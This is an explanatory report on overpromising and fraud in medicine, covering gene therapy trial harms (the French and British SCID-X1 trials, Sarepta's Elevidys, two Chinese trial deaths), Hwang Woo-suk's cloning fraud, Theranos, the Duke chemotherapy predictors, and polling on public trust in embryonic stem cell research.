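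Doctors took blood-forming stem cells from each boy's marrow, infected them in the laboratory with a retrovirus that carried a working IL2RG gene, and returned them to his body. The researchers chose a retrovirus because, unlike adenovirus, it inserts its genetic material into the cell's chromosomes, so every descendant of the cell inherits the new gene. They could not control where in the chromosomes the gene would land.

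The vector also kept the original virus's strong enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of nearby genes. These enhancers acted on the children's own genes as well as on IL2RG. In some cells the vector inserted itself into or just ahead of LMO2, a gene that can cause T-cell leukaemia when it is active in the wrong cells. *LMO2 at 25 years* reports that the vector did not damage the protein-coding part of the gene in any of these cases. The children's cells made normal LMO2 protein when they should not have made any.

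Turning on LMO2 was probably not enough by itself to cause cancer. The leukaemias in the French trial appeared about three to six years after treatment, according to *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*, and the British child's cancer cells had several other genetic changes. Scientists have also asked whether the treatment gene, IL2RG, contributed, because it helps T cells to multiply. In *LMO2 and IL2RG synergize in thymocytes*, Ruggero, Al-Assar and colleagues (2016) concluded from experiments in mice that the two genes act together. If the same is true in children, IL2RG helped to cause the disease, and eliminating the viral enhancers would remove only part of the danger.

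Published accounts of these trials give different numbers, mostly because they count different things. Some report five leukaemias, the total for both countries, and others report four. Four can mean either the cases in France or the cases in both countries with an insertion near LMO2. In the remaining case, a French child, the virus had inserted near another cancer gene, CCND2.

| | France | Britain | Both |
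|---|---|---|---|
| Children treated | 10 or 11 | 10 | 20 or 21 |
| Children who developed leukaemia | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Leukaemias with an insertion near LMO2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Deaths from leukaemia | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Gene Therapies for Primary Immune Deficiencies* reports ten French patients, while *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* reports 11. The difference hardly changes the overall risk, which is 25 per cent with 20 patients and 24 per cent with 21.

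Most of the children benefited. Nine of the 11 French patients improved dramatically, with almost fully restored immune systems. The four French children who later developed leukaemia were all among these nine, and three of the four survived. A one-in-four risk of cancer would be intolerable in a treatment for a mild disease such as Gelsinger's, but the choice was much harder for a boy with SCID-X1 and no matching donor.

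The French authorities suspended the trial after the first two leukaemias, and in January 2003 the FDA stopped American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. That month the French team described the first case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a few months after finding it. The investigators had caused serious harm but did not conceal it. They had also shown benefit before claiming any, although they published the early reports of recovery before the cancers appeared.

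They faced trial suspensions and scientific criticism, but nothing like the American fraud case. The field still suffered, and Samulski avoided the words "gene therapy" in the years that followed. But his recollection does not show how much of this was due to the leukaemias and how much to Gelsinger's death.

### Sarepta and the deaths of 2025

Many gene therapists have since turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), which usually provokes a milder immune reaction than adenovirus but can still kill at high doses. Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company, uses an AAV vector in Elevidys, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. People with this disease, nearly all boys, cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact, and they gradually lose the ability to walk. Elevidys, given as a single infusion, carries a gene for a shortened form of the protein, about a third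 of the natural size.

Doctors had doubts about Elevidys before anyone died. In June 2023 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a treatment on indirect evidence while it looks for proof of benefit. The main trial had missed its primary target, a measure of physical function, and a later trial missed its target in October 2023. The FDA nevertheless extended approval in June 2024 to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* describes this history.

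Then two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure, and the FDA (2025) announced on 24 June 2025 that it was investigating. On 16 July, Sarepta told investors it would lay off 500 employees and add a prominent warning about liver failure. Its shares rose as much as 40 per cent in after-hours trading.

The next day the trade publication BioCentury reported a third death. The patient, a 51-year-old man with a different muscular dystrophy, had received an experimental Sarepta treatment with the same type of vector. He died 80 days after treatment, according to the FDA (2025). Sarepta had not mentioned the death on the investor call. Its chief executive, Douglas Ingram, said it was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand".

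On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that form of muscular dystrophy on clinical hold and withdrew a special status it had given the company's vector technology. It also asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused but complied within days. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal highly unusual.

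Investors already knew of two deaths when Sarepta's shares rose on 16 July. The next day they learned that a third patient had died and that the company had kept quiet about it, so it is unclear from the fall in the share price which alarmed them more. A survey by the bank BMO is more direct evidence of distrust. About 85 per cent of the investors it asked rated the management's credibility at 2 or lower on a scale of 1 to 10. The shares had fallen from $125 at the start of the year to below $13, but they had been dropping for months.

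The FDA may also have been reacting to the publicity. Analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, pointed out that the agency had known of the third death since 3 July and had apparently learned nothing new about the risk to patients who could walk. On 28 July the agency recommended that shipments to those patients resume. It had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. But Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* noted that the announcement did not address the three deaths that had prompted the pause.

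In November the FDA approved a boxed warning, its most prominent kind of warning, for Elevidys. It also limited the treatment to patients who can walk and required a follow-up study of about 200 patients. Physicians had raised the concerns behind these changes from the start, according to BioCentury's *FDA's label changes to Sarepta's Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025). The FDA was therefore partly responsible for the overpromise, because it had approved the treatment for patients who were less likely to benefit and more likely to be harmed. By July 2026 Sarepta had appointed a new chief executive and was facing falling Elevidys sales and new competitors, as Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

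### Two deaths in China

On 23 July 2026 *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, revealed that a six-year-old girl had died in a Shanghai trial 16 months earlier. Borrell (2026), in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, reported that she was falling behind at kindergarten because of a single-letter error in her DNA. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, which impairs development and has no effective treatment. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) described the condition as not life-threatening, so she, like Gelsinger, had much to lose by taking part.

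Her parents had asked the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong in July 2023 to develop a treatment for her. His team chose base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. On 24 March 2025 doctors at Xinhua Hospital infused trillions of viruses carrying the editor into her spinal fluid. She died on 31 March. Two days later the hospital's ethics committee attributed the death to thrombotic microangiopathy, a complication in which clots block small blood vessels, and ended the study.

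Shanghai's city government published the findings of its own inquiry on 13 November 2026, and the Chinese business news site 每经网 reprinted them in full in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). Qiu's team had received a safety report on monkeys in February 2025 and had not promptly passed it to the doctor in charge of the trial, so nobody acted on its warning signals. The hospital's ethics committee had asked for missing safety data but approved the trial without them. The hospital had told the parents about serious complications but had not drawn their attention to the risk of death.

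The parents had put 5.34 million yuan (about $740,000) into the project, including the cost of making the virus and testing it in animals. They had also given team members money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan. In February 2026 the team published its animal work in *Nature* without mentioning the girl's death, the monkey safety results or the gifts. The city's investigators found no fabricated data, but they found that some methods differed from the published description.

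After the death, the hospital paid a fine of about $3,600 and the responsible physician received verbal counselling, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The heavier penalties came after the press reports. *Nature* warned readers about the paper, and the university opened an investigation. Qiu and the paper's first author, Yang, were dismissed at the end of the city's inquiry and lost access to public research grants for five years. Local authorities had known of the death long before then, so publicity seems to have prompted the heavier penalties.

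China's central government tightened its rules in June 2026, before news of the girl's death broke. It restricted advanced cell and gene therapy trials to certain hospitals and banned institutions from charging patients for research. The news therefore cannot explain the reform, although officials may have known about her case.

The girl's parents told Borrell they had come forward because they were angry at the lack of accountability. Her father said they had not realised how unusual and dangerous many of the arrangements were. Seven outside experts who reviewed the case were concerned that the team had played down the risks and gone ahead although success was unlikely. If they are right, the researchers overpromised mainly in private, to the family, and the wider public had no broken promise of its own to resent. The death still drew public attention in China, as the city's inquiry acknowledged.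 McCarthy reported for CNN, in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, that the trial had raised serious ethical concerns about the country's biomedical industry.

Two weeks after that story broke, the Shanghai company HuidaGene Therapeutics disclosed that a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had died in August 2025 in its own gene-editing trial. The company blamed a severe immune reaction that had caused the child's lungs to fail. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reported that the child was the fourth and last patient and had received a high dose of an AAV vector.

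HuidaGene's chief executive, Alvin Luk, had presented results from the first two patients at a large American gene therapy conference earlier in 2025. When the fourth patient died, the public heard nothing about it for a year, until the news site STAT had spent months investigating. HuidaGene said that the hospital's oversight process had received a report of the death in time and that the company had sent its analysis to a journal in January 2026. Both statements can be true, because Chinese hospitals may run trials of this kind without approval from the national drug regulator, but both channels were confidential.

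William Haseltine, a former Harvard researcher and biotechnology executive, argues in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* that families who enrol a sick child in a trial accept more risk than anyone who takes a licensed medicine. In return, researchers promise to run the trial competently and report what happens. They can break that promise without exaggerating the treatment's benefits.

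## Stem cells and diagnostics: results that were false

The gene therapists who overpromised had real treatments, and the harm came from giving them to people. The stem cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk, the blood-testing company Theranos and a cancer laboratory at Duke University in North Carolina claimed to have working technology that they did not have. No patient collapsed within days of an infusion to reveal the problem, so someone had to check the claims and then persuade others to listen. In the meantime, women gave eggs, customers bought tests and cancer patients received treatment based on false results.

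### Hwang Woo-suk's cloned cells

A transplant grown from another person's embryonic stem cells would face rejection, like any other transplant. Cloning promised to avoid this by producing stem cells with the patient's own genes. A scientist would replace the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of one of the patient's skin cells, let the egg develop for a few days, and take stem cells from the resulting embryo.

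On 12 February 2004 Hwang, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, and his colleagues announced that they had made 30 cloned human embryos and obtained a line of stem cells from one, according to EBSCO's *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells*. In May 2005 they reported 11 more lines, matched to sick and disabled patients. Both papers appeared in *Science*.

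The second paper mattered more for medicine. In 2004 Hwang's team had reported using 242 eggs to get a single stem cell line, too many for a practical treatment because human eggs are scarce and donors undergo hormone injections and a surgical procedure. In 2005 the team reported 11 lines from 185 eggs, or about one for every 17. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, American scientists worried publicly that President Bush's limits on federal funding had let South Korea overtake them.

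Hwang wrote that the women who gave the eggs were unpaid volunteers, according to Clay's *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005*, but his team had paid some of them. The university's investigators later counted 2,061 eggs from 129 women and found that the team had used at least 273 for the 2005 paper, BioWorld reported. Two of the donors were junior researchers in Hwang's laboratory. Heise's *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online* explains that this breaches research ethics because a woman whose career depends on the head of the laboratory cannot easily refuse him.

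Hwang's handling of the egg donations would have been a scandal even if the cells had been genuine. He said that he had known nothing about the donations, but the university's final report, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*, established that he had gone to the hospital with one of the two women. In May 2003 his team had also given its female technicians a consent form for donating eggs.

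### How Hwang's colleagues and reporters exposed him

A researcher who had worked on the 2004 paper contacted the Seoul broadcaster MBC, according to Science Chronicle (2016). Reporters from its investigative programme *PD Notebook* then questioned Hwang's co-workers. The public sided with Hwang. Sponsors cancelled their advertisements, callers threatened the station, and MBC suspended the programme on 7 December 2005, according to BioEdge. Some of his supporters argued that reporters should have kept quiet even if he had lied, because the truth would help American competitors. About 2,000 supporters marched with candles and flags, according to the Los Angeles Times article *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*.

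Anonymous users of a Korean website for biologists then pointed out signs of image manipulation in the 2005 paper. Hwang asked his university to investigate and clear his name, and on 12 December it announced that it would investigate, according to Pincock's *Seoul University to investigate Hwang cells*. BioEd Online reported that Roh Sung-il, a fertility specialist who had worked with Hwang, publicly questioned whether any of the 11 cell lines were real.

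The university announced its first findings on 23 December. Only two of the 11 lines had existed when Hwang's team submitted the paper. According to McCook's *Hwang faked results, says panel*, contamination had reportedly destroyed four of the other nine, the team had not confirmed that three more were stem cells, and it had no records of the remaining two. The panel said honest error could not explain the data, according to Bioethics Today's *Seoul National University*. DNA tests then showed that the two surviving lines came from ordinary fertilised embryos at Roh's hospital.

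Many scientists still hoped that the 2004 paper would hold up. In its final report, on 10 January 2006, the panel concluded that Hwang had never produced stem cells from a cloned human embryo, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*. The DNA of the 2004 line did not match that of the woman whose cell he was supposed to have cloned. According to BioEd Online, the line had come from an egg that began to develop without fertilisation. The team might at first have mistaken it for a clone, but that would not explain the DNA fingerprints that somebody had invented to show a perfect match. The panel confirmed that Hwang's cloned dog, an Afghan hound called Snuppy, was genuine.

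*Science* retracted both papers that month, and prosecutors indicted Hwang in May. In 2009 a Seoul court convicted him of embezzling research money and buying eggs illegally, and gave him a suspended sentence. It acquitted him of obtaining corporate donations by fraud, so no court punished him for the false papers.

Hak Soo Han, a producer at *PD Notebook*, thought Hwang had faked the results because he was under severe pressure. Hwang's earlier achievements, such as cloning a cow in 1999, had made him a national star, but no journal publication supported them. Han told *Nature*, in a report carried by BioEd Online, that publishing human cloning in a leading journal would have "shatter[ed] all doubts for good".

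Defenders of the field argued that other laboratories would eventually have caught the fraud by failing to repeat the work. That might not have happened soon. Scientific American's *Down in Flames* reports that scientists elsewhere had been trying and failing to match Hwang's results, and realised why only when he confessed. Researchers who cannot repeat a celebrated result usually suspect their own technique first, particularly with a procedure this delicate. An American team eventually obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2013.

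### What Theranos sold

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in California in 2003, when she was 19. The company promised to run blood tests from "a simple finger stick" (New York Times, in KFF Health News' *CMS*, 2016), while an ordinary laboratory takes one or more tubes from a vein in the arm. From September 2013, customers in Arizona and California could order more than 200 tests, many of them at pharmacies, for much less than other laboratories charged.

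Theranos had built its own machine, the Edison, but it could run only tests that use antibodies to catch a particular substance in the blood, such as a hormone. It could not count blood cells or measure salts such as potassium. Theranos never used it for more than about a dozen of the tests it sold. Its staff ran the rest on commercial analysers from companies such as Siemens, often using blood drawn from the arm. For some tests, they diluted finger-prick samples to make enough liquid for these analysers. Dilution lowers the concentration of the substance being measured, sometimes below the range in which the manufacturer has shown that the analyser works.

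So customers and investors falsely believed that a new machine ran the tests and that the results were reliable. The second belief mattered more to patients.

### Inside the Theranos laboratory

Two young employees noticed the problems early. Tyler Shultz complained to Holmes in 2014 that the company was ignoring failed quality checks, and left when she did not act. In September 2015, Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces CLIA. Shultz also became a source for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who reported in October 2015 that the Edison handled only a small fraction of the company's tests and that employees doubted its accuracy.

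Inspectors completed their visits to the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, on 20 November 2015 and received the last of the company's documents on 23 December. On 25 January 2016 CMS told Theranos that it had broken five of the main requirements of the law. Its violation in haematology, which covers tests on blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016), the phrase means that a laboratory's failings have caused serious injury or death, or are likely to. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of the more than 17,000 laboratories CMS had surveyed were deficient in haematology.

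The inspectors' concerns included the prothrombin time test, according to Dark Daily (2016). The test measures how quickly blood clots, and doctors use it to adjust the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the result wrongly shows that the blood is clotting too fast, the doctor raises the dose and the patient may bleed. If it wrongly shows that the blood is clotting too slowly, the doctor lowers the dose and the patient may have a stroke.

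Theranos replied on 12 February. CMS (2016) rejected the reply on 18 March, writing that it showed "a lack of understanding of the CLIA requirements". The company cited exhibits it had not included, and for several faults it concluded, without explanation, that "No patient impact is expected". In one round of external checks in 2014, four of the laboratory's five results for troponin, a protein used to detect heart attacks, were unacceptable when compared with those of all the other participants. Theranos appeared to have judged itself against a range it had put together from unrelated data.

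Until 15 May 2014 the laboratory had no quality control procedure for the Edison. Staff ran control samples with known values, but CMS could not find out what rules they had used to decide how many to run or which results to accept. Theranos now proposed to review past control readings ten at a time and cancel patients' results from any period in which the readings' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their average) exceeded 30 per cent.

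If a control sample has a true value of 100 and the coefficient of variation is 30 per cent, about a third of readings would be below 70 or above 130, assuming errors follow a bell curve. A period just inside the limit would have passed, although such readings for real patients would often have misled their doctors. Laboratories normally expect hormone tests to vary by less than 10 per cent. CMS also complained that Theranos had not shown whether it had sent corrected reports to patients whose results were in doubt.

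That spring the company voided every result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, and corrected or voided many results from its commercial machines. About a tenth of the nearly eight million results it had given customers in Arizona had to be corrected or voided, according to the state's 2017 settlement with the company. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016 and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

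In January 2022 a jury in California convicted Holmes of three counts of defrauding investors and one of conspiring to do so. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. In July a second jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, on all 12 counts, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to a little over 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

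### How an inaccurate test harms patients

It is hard to show that a bad blood test injured any particular person. One customer who testified at Holmes's trial had been told, based on Theranos's results, that she was losing her pregnancy, but she later gave birth to a healthy daughter. Calculations give a better idea of the scale than single cases like hers.

The results of testing depend on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease, sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a treatable disease with a prevalence of 1 per cent, so 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. A good test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99 per cent, and a poor one has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. All these figures are invented.

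| | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a positive result | 99 | 80 |
| Ill people with a negative result | 1 | 20 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 99 | 990 |
| Healthy people with a negative result | 9,801 | 8,910 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 50% | 7% |

The poor test gives the right answer for 8,990 of the 10,000 people, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 90 per cent accurate. But 990 healthy people test positive and face worry, further tests and perhaps treatment they do not need, and 20 people who are ill test negative and are wrongly reassured. A fake test that was negative for everyone would be 99 per cent accurate.

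Doctors partly protect patients from poor tests by choosing whom to test. If doctors order the poor test only for people whose symptoms suggest the disease, and 30 per cent of them have it, 10,000 tests produce 2,400 correct positive results and 700 false ones. A positive result is right 77 per cent of the time, although the test still misses 600 people who have the disease. Holmes wanted healthy people to order their own tests, cheaply and often. Few of them would have had the disease, so false positives would have far outnumbered real cases.

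Repeating the test helps only if the errors are random. If they are, a second round of the poor test would clear 891 of the 990 healthy people among the 1,070 with a positive result in the table, but would miss another 16 who are ill. If the machine reads too high because of something in a person's blood, it will probably do so again, and the second result will make the doctor more confident in the first, wrong one.

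Theranos sold its test results directly to the people they could harm, whereas Hwang's false results reached no patients apart from the women who gave eggs. Cancelling a test result a year or two later cannot undo a decision that a doctor has already based on it.

### The Duke predictors

At Duke, the risk was that patients would be given the wrong drug. Chemotherapy helps some patients and only harms others, and doctors often cannot tell in advance who will benefit. Anil Potti, a cancer doctor, and Joseph Nevins, a senior geneticist, claimed to have a test that could predict this. They published it online in *Nature Medicine* on 22 October 2006.

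Potti's team started with 60 standard lines of human cancer cells on which scientists have tried every chemotherapy drug. For each drug, they chose the lines it killed most easily and those it killed least easily, and looked for genes that were more active in one group than the other. They then measured the same genes in a patient's tumour and used a statistical model to decide which group it resembled. *Discover* magazine named the method one of the year's top genetics stories. Potti's team and European colleagues later suggested that it could raise the response rate in a group of breast cancer patients from 44 to 70 per cent.

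Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the test and asked two of the center's statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to examine it. They sent their first questions to Duke on 8 November 2006, 17 days after the paper appeared, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). They could not reproduce the published results from the published data.

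Baggerly and Coombes then worked backwards from the results to infer what somebody must have done to the data, a method they call "forensic bioinformatics" in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009). Their first case was doxorubicin (also called adriamycin), a common chemotherapy drug. The Duke team said it had tested its predictions on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. In the study that supplied the samples, 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant, almost the reverse.

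The Duke team had posted a file of numbers without saying which cell lines they belonged to. Baggerly and Coombes identified the lines by matching all 8,958 rows to public data. The lines labeled sensitive to adriamycin included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant". The labels were reversed, so a model trained on them would select the patients least likely to benefit from the drug.

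Only 84 of the file's 122 test samples were distinct. One appeared four times, marked once as sensitive and three times as resistant. When the statisticians complained, the Duke team replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

For cisplatin, a drug for lung and other cancers, the genes in the published list did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones. The genes one row further down the spreadsheet did, and Baggerly and Coombes used them to reproduce the published diagram exactly. Someone had misaligned two columns by one row, which explained 41 of the 45 genetic measurements on the list. The Duke team had singled out the other four as biologically convincing because they involved genes that repair DNA. Two of those four could not have come from the data, because the chip that the original researchers used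 did not measure them.

Baggerly and Coombes also checked the best result in the breast cancer study. Such a test is usually scored by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who responded above one who did not, so a coin toss scores 0.5. The published score was 0.943, but they got 0.348, which is worse than guessing. In a paper on a fourth drug, temozolomide, the diagram presented as that drug's results was actually the cisplatin diagram.

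### Patients in the Duke trials

Meanwhile, Duke's doctors had begun three trials that used the test to choose patients' chemotherapy. The first, for advanced lung cancer, began enrolling patients in June 2007. The third, for breast cancer, began in April 2008, five months after *Nature Medicine* published a letter from the statisticians and a reply in which Potti and Nevins insisted that their approach was sound. By July 2010 the trials had enrolled 127 people, according to the Institute of Medicine, although The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015) gives 117. All the drugs were standard treatments, so the danger was that the test would lead doctors to give a patient the less suitable one.

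Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, saw the same problems. A standard way to check a model is to build it from some of the samples and test it on the rest. Perez found that the laboratory chose its genes using all the samples, including those it had supposedly held back, which made the model look better than it was. He wrote to a colleague that the laboratory was also "erasing the samples that don't fit" from the figures. In the spring of 2008 he gave the deans a three-page memo, in which he wrote that people had labelled his concerns a "difference of opinion" (Perez, 2015, *The Med Student's Memo*).

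Duke's officials let Nevins look into Perez's complaint about Potti, who was Nevins's own protégé. On 16 April Nevins and Potti promised to recheck every dataset, according to internal emails reported by The Cancer Letter. Statisticians told the newsletter that a thorough check would have revealed the fraud two years earlier. Perez left the laboratory and repeated a year of his training. Duke later told the Institute of Medicine that no whistle-blower had come forward, but in 2015 it said it had supported Perez throughout.

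*Nature Medicine* rejected a second letter from Baggerly and Coombes, and two cancer journals rejected others. The statisticians published in a statistics journal in September 2009, and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) raised its own concerns with Duke that month. Duke suspended the trials in October and asked two outside statisticians to review the method.

While the reviewers were working, the Duke team posted new data. Baggerly and Coombes report in *Modifications to "Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines"* that at least 43 of the 59 test samples were mislabelled and that they could not identify the other 16. They sent this analysis to Duke at once. Nevins asked the university's leaders to keep it from the reviewers, and they agreed because they feared it would bias the review. The reviewers complained that they could not find a full description of the method, but judged it "viable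 and likely to succeed". The trials resumed early in 2010.

Lisa McShane, a statistician at the NCI, then tried and failed to reproduce the cisplatin results. Neither her work nor three years of objections from Texas stopped the trials. In July 2010 The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have won a Rhodes Scholarship, a prestigious award for study at Oxford. Days later 33 statisticians wrote to Harold Varmus, by then the NCI's director, asking for the trials to be halted, and Duke suspended them again. Cook (2015), in *New development in cancer research scandal*, observed that "résumé padding" rather than bad science had been the final straw.

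A Duke statistician then traced the cisplatin data to their source and found that the measurements the NCI had received differed from the originals. With the original data, the test had no predictive value. Duke reported this to the NCI on 22 October 2010, four years after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared online, and closed the trials over the next few months. Some of the investigators held patents on the tests or interests in companies set up to sell them. Duke asked 162 of Potti's co-authors about 40 papers, and none had raised a concern before the university contacted them.

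The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) reported that Potti had reversed the outcomes of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset and 46 of 89 in another. He had also claimed in a federal grant application that six of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Journals retracted nine papers. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) described the settlement as a five-year bar from federal research money, but the official notice only required supervision of any federally funded research he did in that time.

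### Who caught them, and how long it took

| | First known warning | Public exposure | Official finding | Time from first claim to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | 2005, a member of his team | Late 2005, MBC and scientists online | January 2006 | 23 months |
| Theranos | 2014, laboratory staff | October 2015, *Wall Street Journal* | January 2016 | 28 months from the first sales at pharmacies |
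| Duke | November 2006, outside statisticians | October 2009, The Cancer Letter | October 2010 | 48 months |

Insiders at Theranos and Duke warned their superiors without success, and Hwang's colleague went to a broadcaster. In each case, the organisation's leaders or its regulator acted decisively only after someone outside the organisation made the problem public. Ordinary review did little to help. According to Scientific American, even the strongest defenders of peer review conceded that it cannot expose deliberate wrongdoing. Duke's own committee had relied on the journals' decisions when it approved the trials.

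The Duke case took the longest, although qualified critics had spotted the errors within weeks. The difference seems to come from what the investigators could examine. Seoul National University's panel took the cells, tested their DNA and finished in a month. Federal inspectors went to the Theranos laboratory and read its records. Duke's outside reviewers had data and explanations from the people under investigation. An analysis of falsified data can be correct, and the reviewers cleared a method that did not work.

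The mathematics also made it easier for Duke's leaders to delay. They said they had taken the dispute for a disagreement over obscure methods. A false claim to a scholarship or a duplicated photograph is easier to understand, and reporters could explain either in a sentence.

### Fraud, error and ordinary failure

Hwang's papers were fraudulent. His team reported cell lines that did not exist, and the DNA fingerprints were made up. He also wronged the egg donors.

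Theranos's Edison device could not do what Holmes had hoped. Many inventions fail this way, and the failure harms nobody if the inventor admits it. The jury found that Holmes had instead deceived investors. Much of what the inspectors found, such as missing procedures and unsigned documents, looks more like incompetence than deceit, and it may have endangered patients as much as any lie did. Holmes's jury did not convict her of defrauding patients, but a separate jury convicted Balwani of it.

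The Duke predictors involved all three. The misaligned spreadsheet was almost certainly an accident, because nobody gains by misaligning one on purpose. The idea that cancer cells in a dish can reveal which drug will help a patient was reasonable, and would have been an ordinary failure if the team had tested it honestly. Potti's altered data on 24 patients are hard to explain as a mistake. According to the Institute of Medicine, twelve were wrong in each direction, so the totals still matched those of the original study and a quick check would have found no problem. Nevins and the deans defended the work long after they had good reason to doubt it, but the government's finding concerned only Potti.

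Baggerly and Coombes accused nobody of fraud in 2009. They wrote that the most common errors are simple ones, and cited other scientists' attempt to reproduce 18 genetics papers from a leading journal, ten of which could not be reproduced even in principle. Cook regretted that the Duke case had turned out to be fraud, because sloppiness is much more common and the case would have been a good lesson in it. False results caused by ordinary errors seldom reach television, so most of the broken promises the public hears about also involve lying. This makes it hard to tell whether people who lose faith in a field are reacting to the exaggeration or to the dishonesty.

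## What happened to public trust

American pollsters were already asking about embryonic stem cells every year when Hwang's fraud came to light in the winter of 2005, and they repeated the same questions afterwards. This makes public opinion better measured for his case than for any of the other medical failures. But the questions were mostly about whether the research was right or should continue, and people's answers to those don't show whether they trust the scientists.

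### Embryonic stem cells in American polls

Every May the polling company Gallup asks Americans whether research on stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable. According to Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*, 60 per cent thought so in early May 2005, two weeks before Hwang announced his patient-matched stem cells. The figure was 61 per cent in May 2006, the week prosecutors finished investigating him, and 64 per cent in 2007. The share who called the research morally wrong fell from 33 to 30 per cent. In May 2026, 59 per cent called it acceptable, one point lower than before the scandal.

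These answers measure moral acceptance, not trust, and an American who sees nothing wrong with the research can despise Hwang without changing her answer.

Two other pollsters asked different questions and found that support had slipped. Virginia Commonwealth University surveyed about 1,000 adults by telephone each year. Its *Americans’ Support For Embryonic Stem Cell Research Declines* (2006) reported that the share in favour of the research fell from 58 per cent in 2005 to 54 per cent in November 2006. Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* reported a larger fall over two years.

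| Pollster and answer | 2005, before the exposure | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: the research is morally acceptable | 60% | 61% (2006) |
| Gallup: ease or drop the limits on federal funding | 53% | 60% (2007) |
| VCU: favour the research | 58% | 54% (2006) |
| VCU: would support using the cells to treat oneself or family | 68% | 70% (2006) |
| VCU: embryonic cells hold the greatest promise of any stem cells | 14% | 22% (2006) |
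| Pew: the research matters more than protecting embryos | 57% | 51% (2007) |

In these polls, Pew's six-point fall is the best evidence of a backlash, and its timing is consistent with one. VCU's fall is about as large as chance could produce, because each of its surveys had a margin of error of three points, and the margin for a difference between two such surveys is a little over four.

VCU's other survey results do not suggest disappointment either. After the fraud, more people thought that embryonic cells held the greatest promise. Opposition to the research rose from 64 to 77 per cent among people who wanted abortion banned in all circumstances, partly because fewer of them had no opinion. Among people who thought abortion should always be legal, support barely changed, from 77 to 76 per cent. If Hwang had made Americans doubt stem cell scientists, support should have fallen even among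 people with no moral objection to the work.

Politics is a likelier cause. President Bush vetoed a bill to widen federal funding in July 2006, and candidates fought over the issue in that autumn's elections. This explanation remains a guess, because David Urban, who ran the VCU survey, thought the election might have affected the question about which cells were most promising but not the others. Support had also changed in earlier years without any scandal. VCU's *Public Values Science But Wary of Cloning, Stem Cell Research* (2002) reported a clear drop, and its *More Americans than ever support embryonic stem-cell research* (2005) reported a rise of 11 points in two years. By March 2009 support was back at 57 per cent (VCU, 2009).

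In the 2006 survey, 87 per cent of respondents also said that science had helped to make society better. Urban reported that answers to nearly every question except the one on embryonic stem cells matched those of the previous five years. That period included the first leukaemias in the French gene therapy trial and Hwang's fall.

Still, a scandal in Korea was only a mild test of American opinion. In May 2005, 42 per cent of Gallup's respondents were following the stem cell debate "not too closely" or not at all, so many probably never learned who Hwang was. Pew found 62 per cent support among people who had heard a lot about the issue and 33 per cent among those who had heard nothing. So the people most likely to know about the fraud were also the most supportive, but they may have been more supportive before it too.

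### Gene therapy and diagnostic tests

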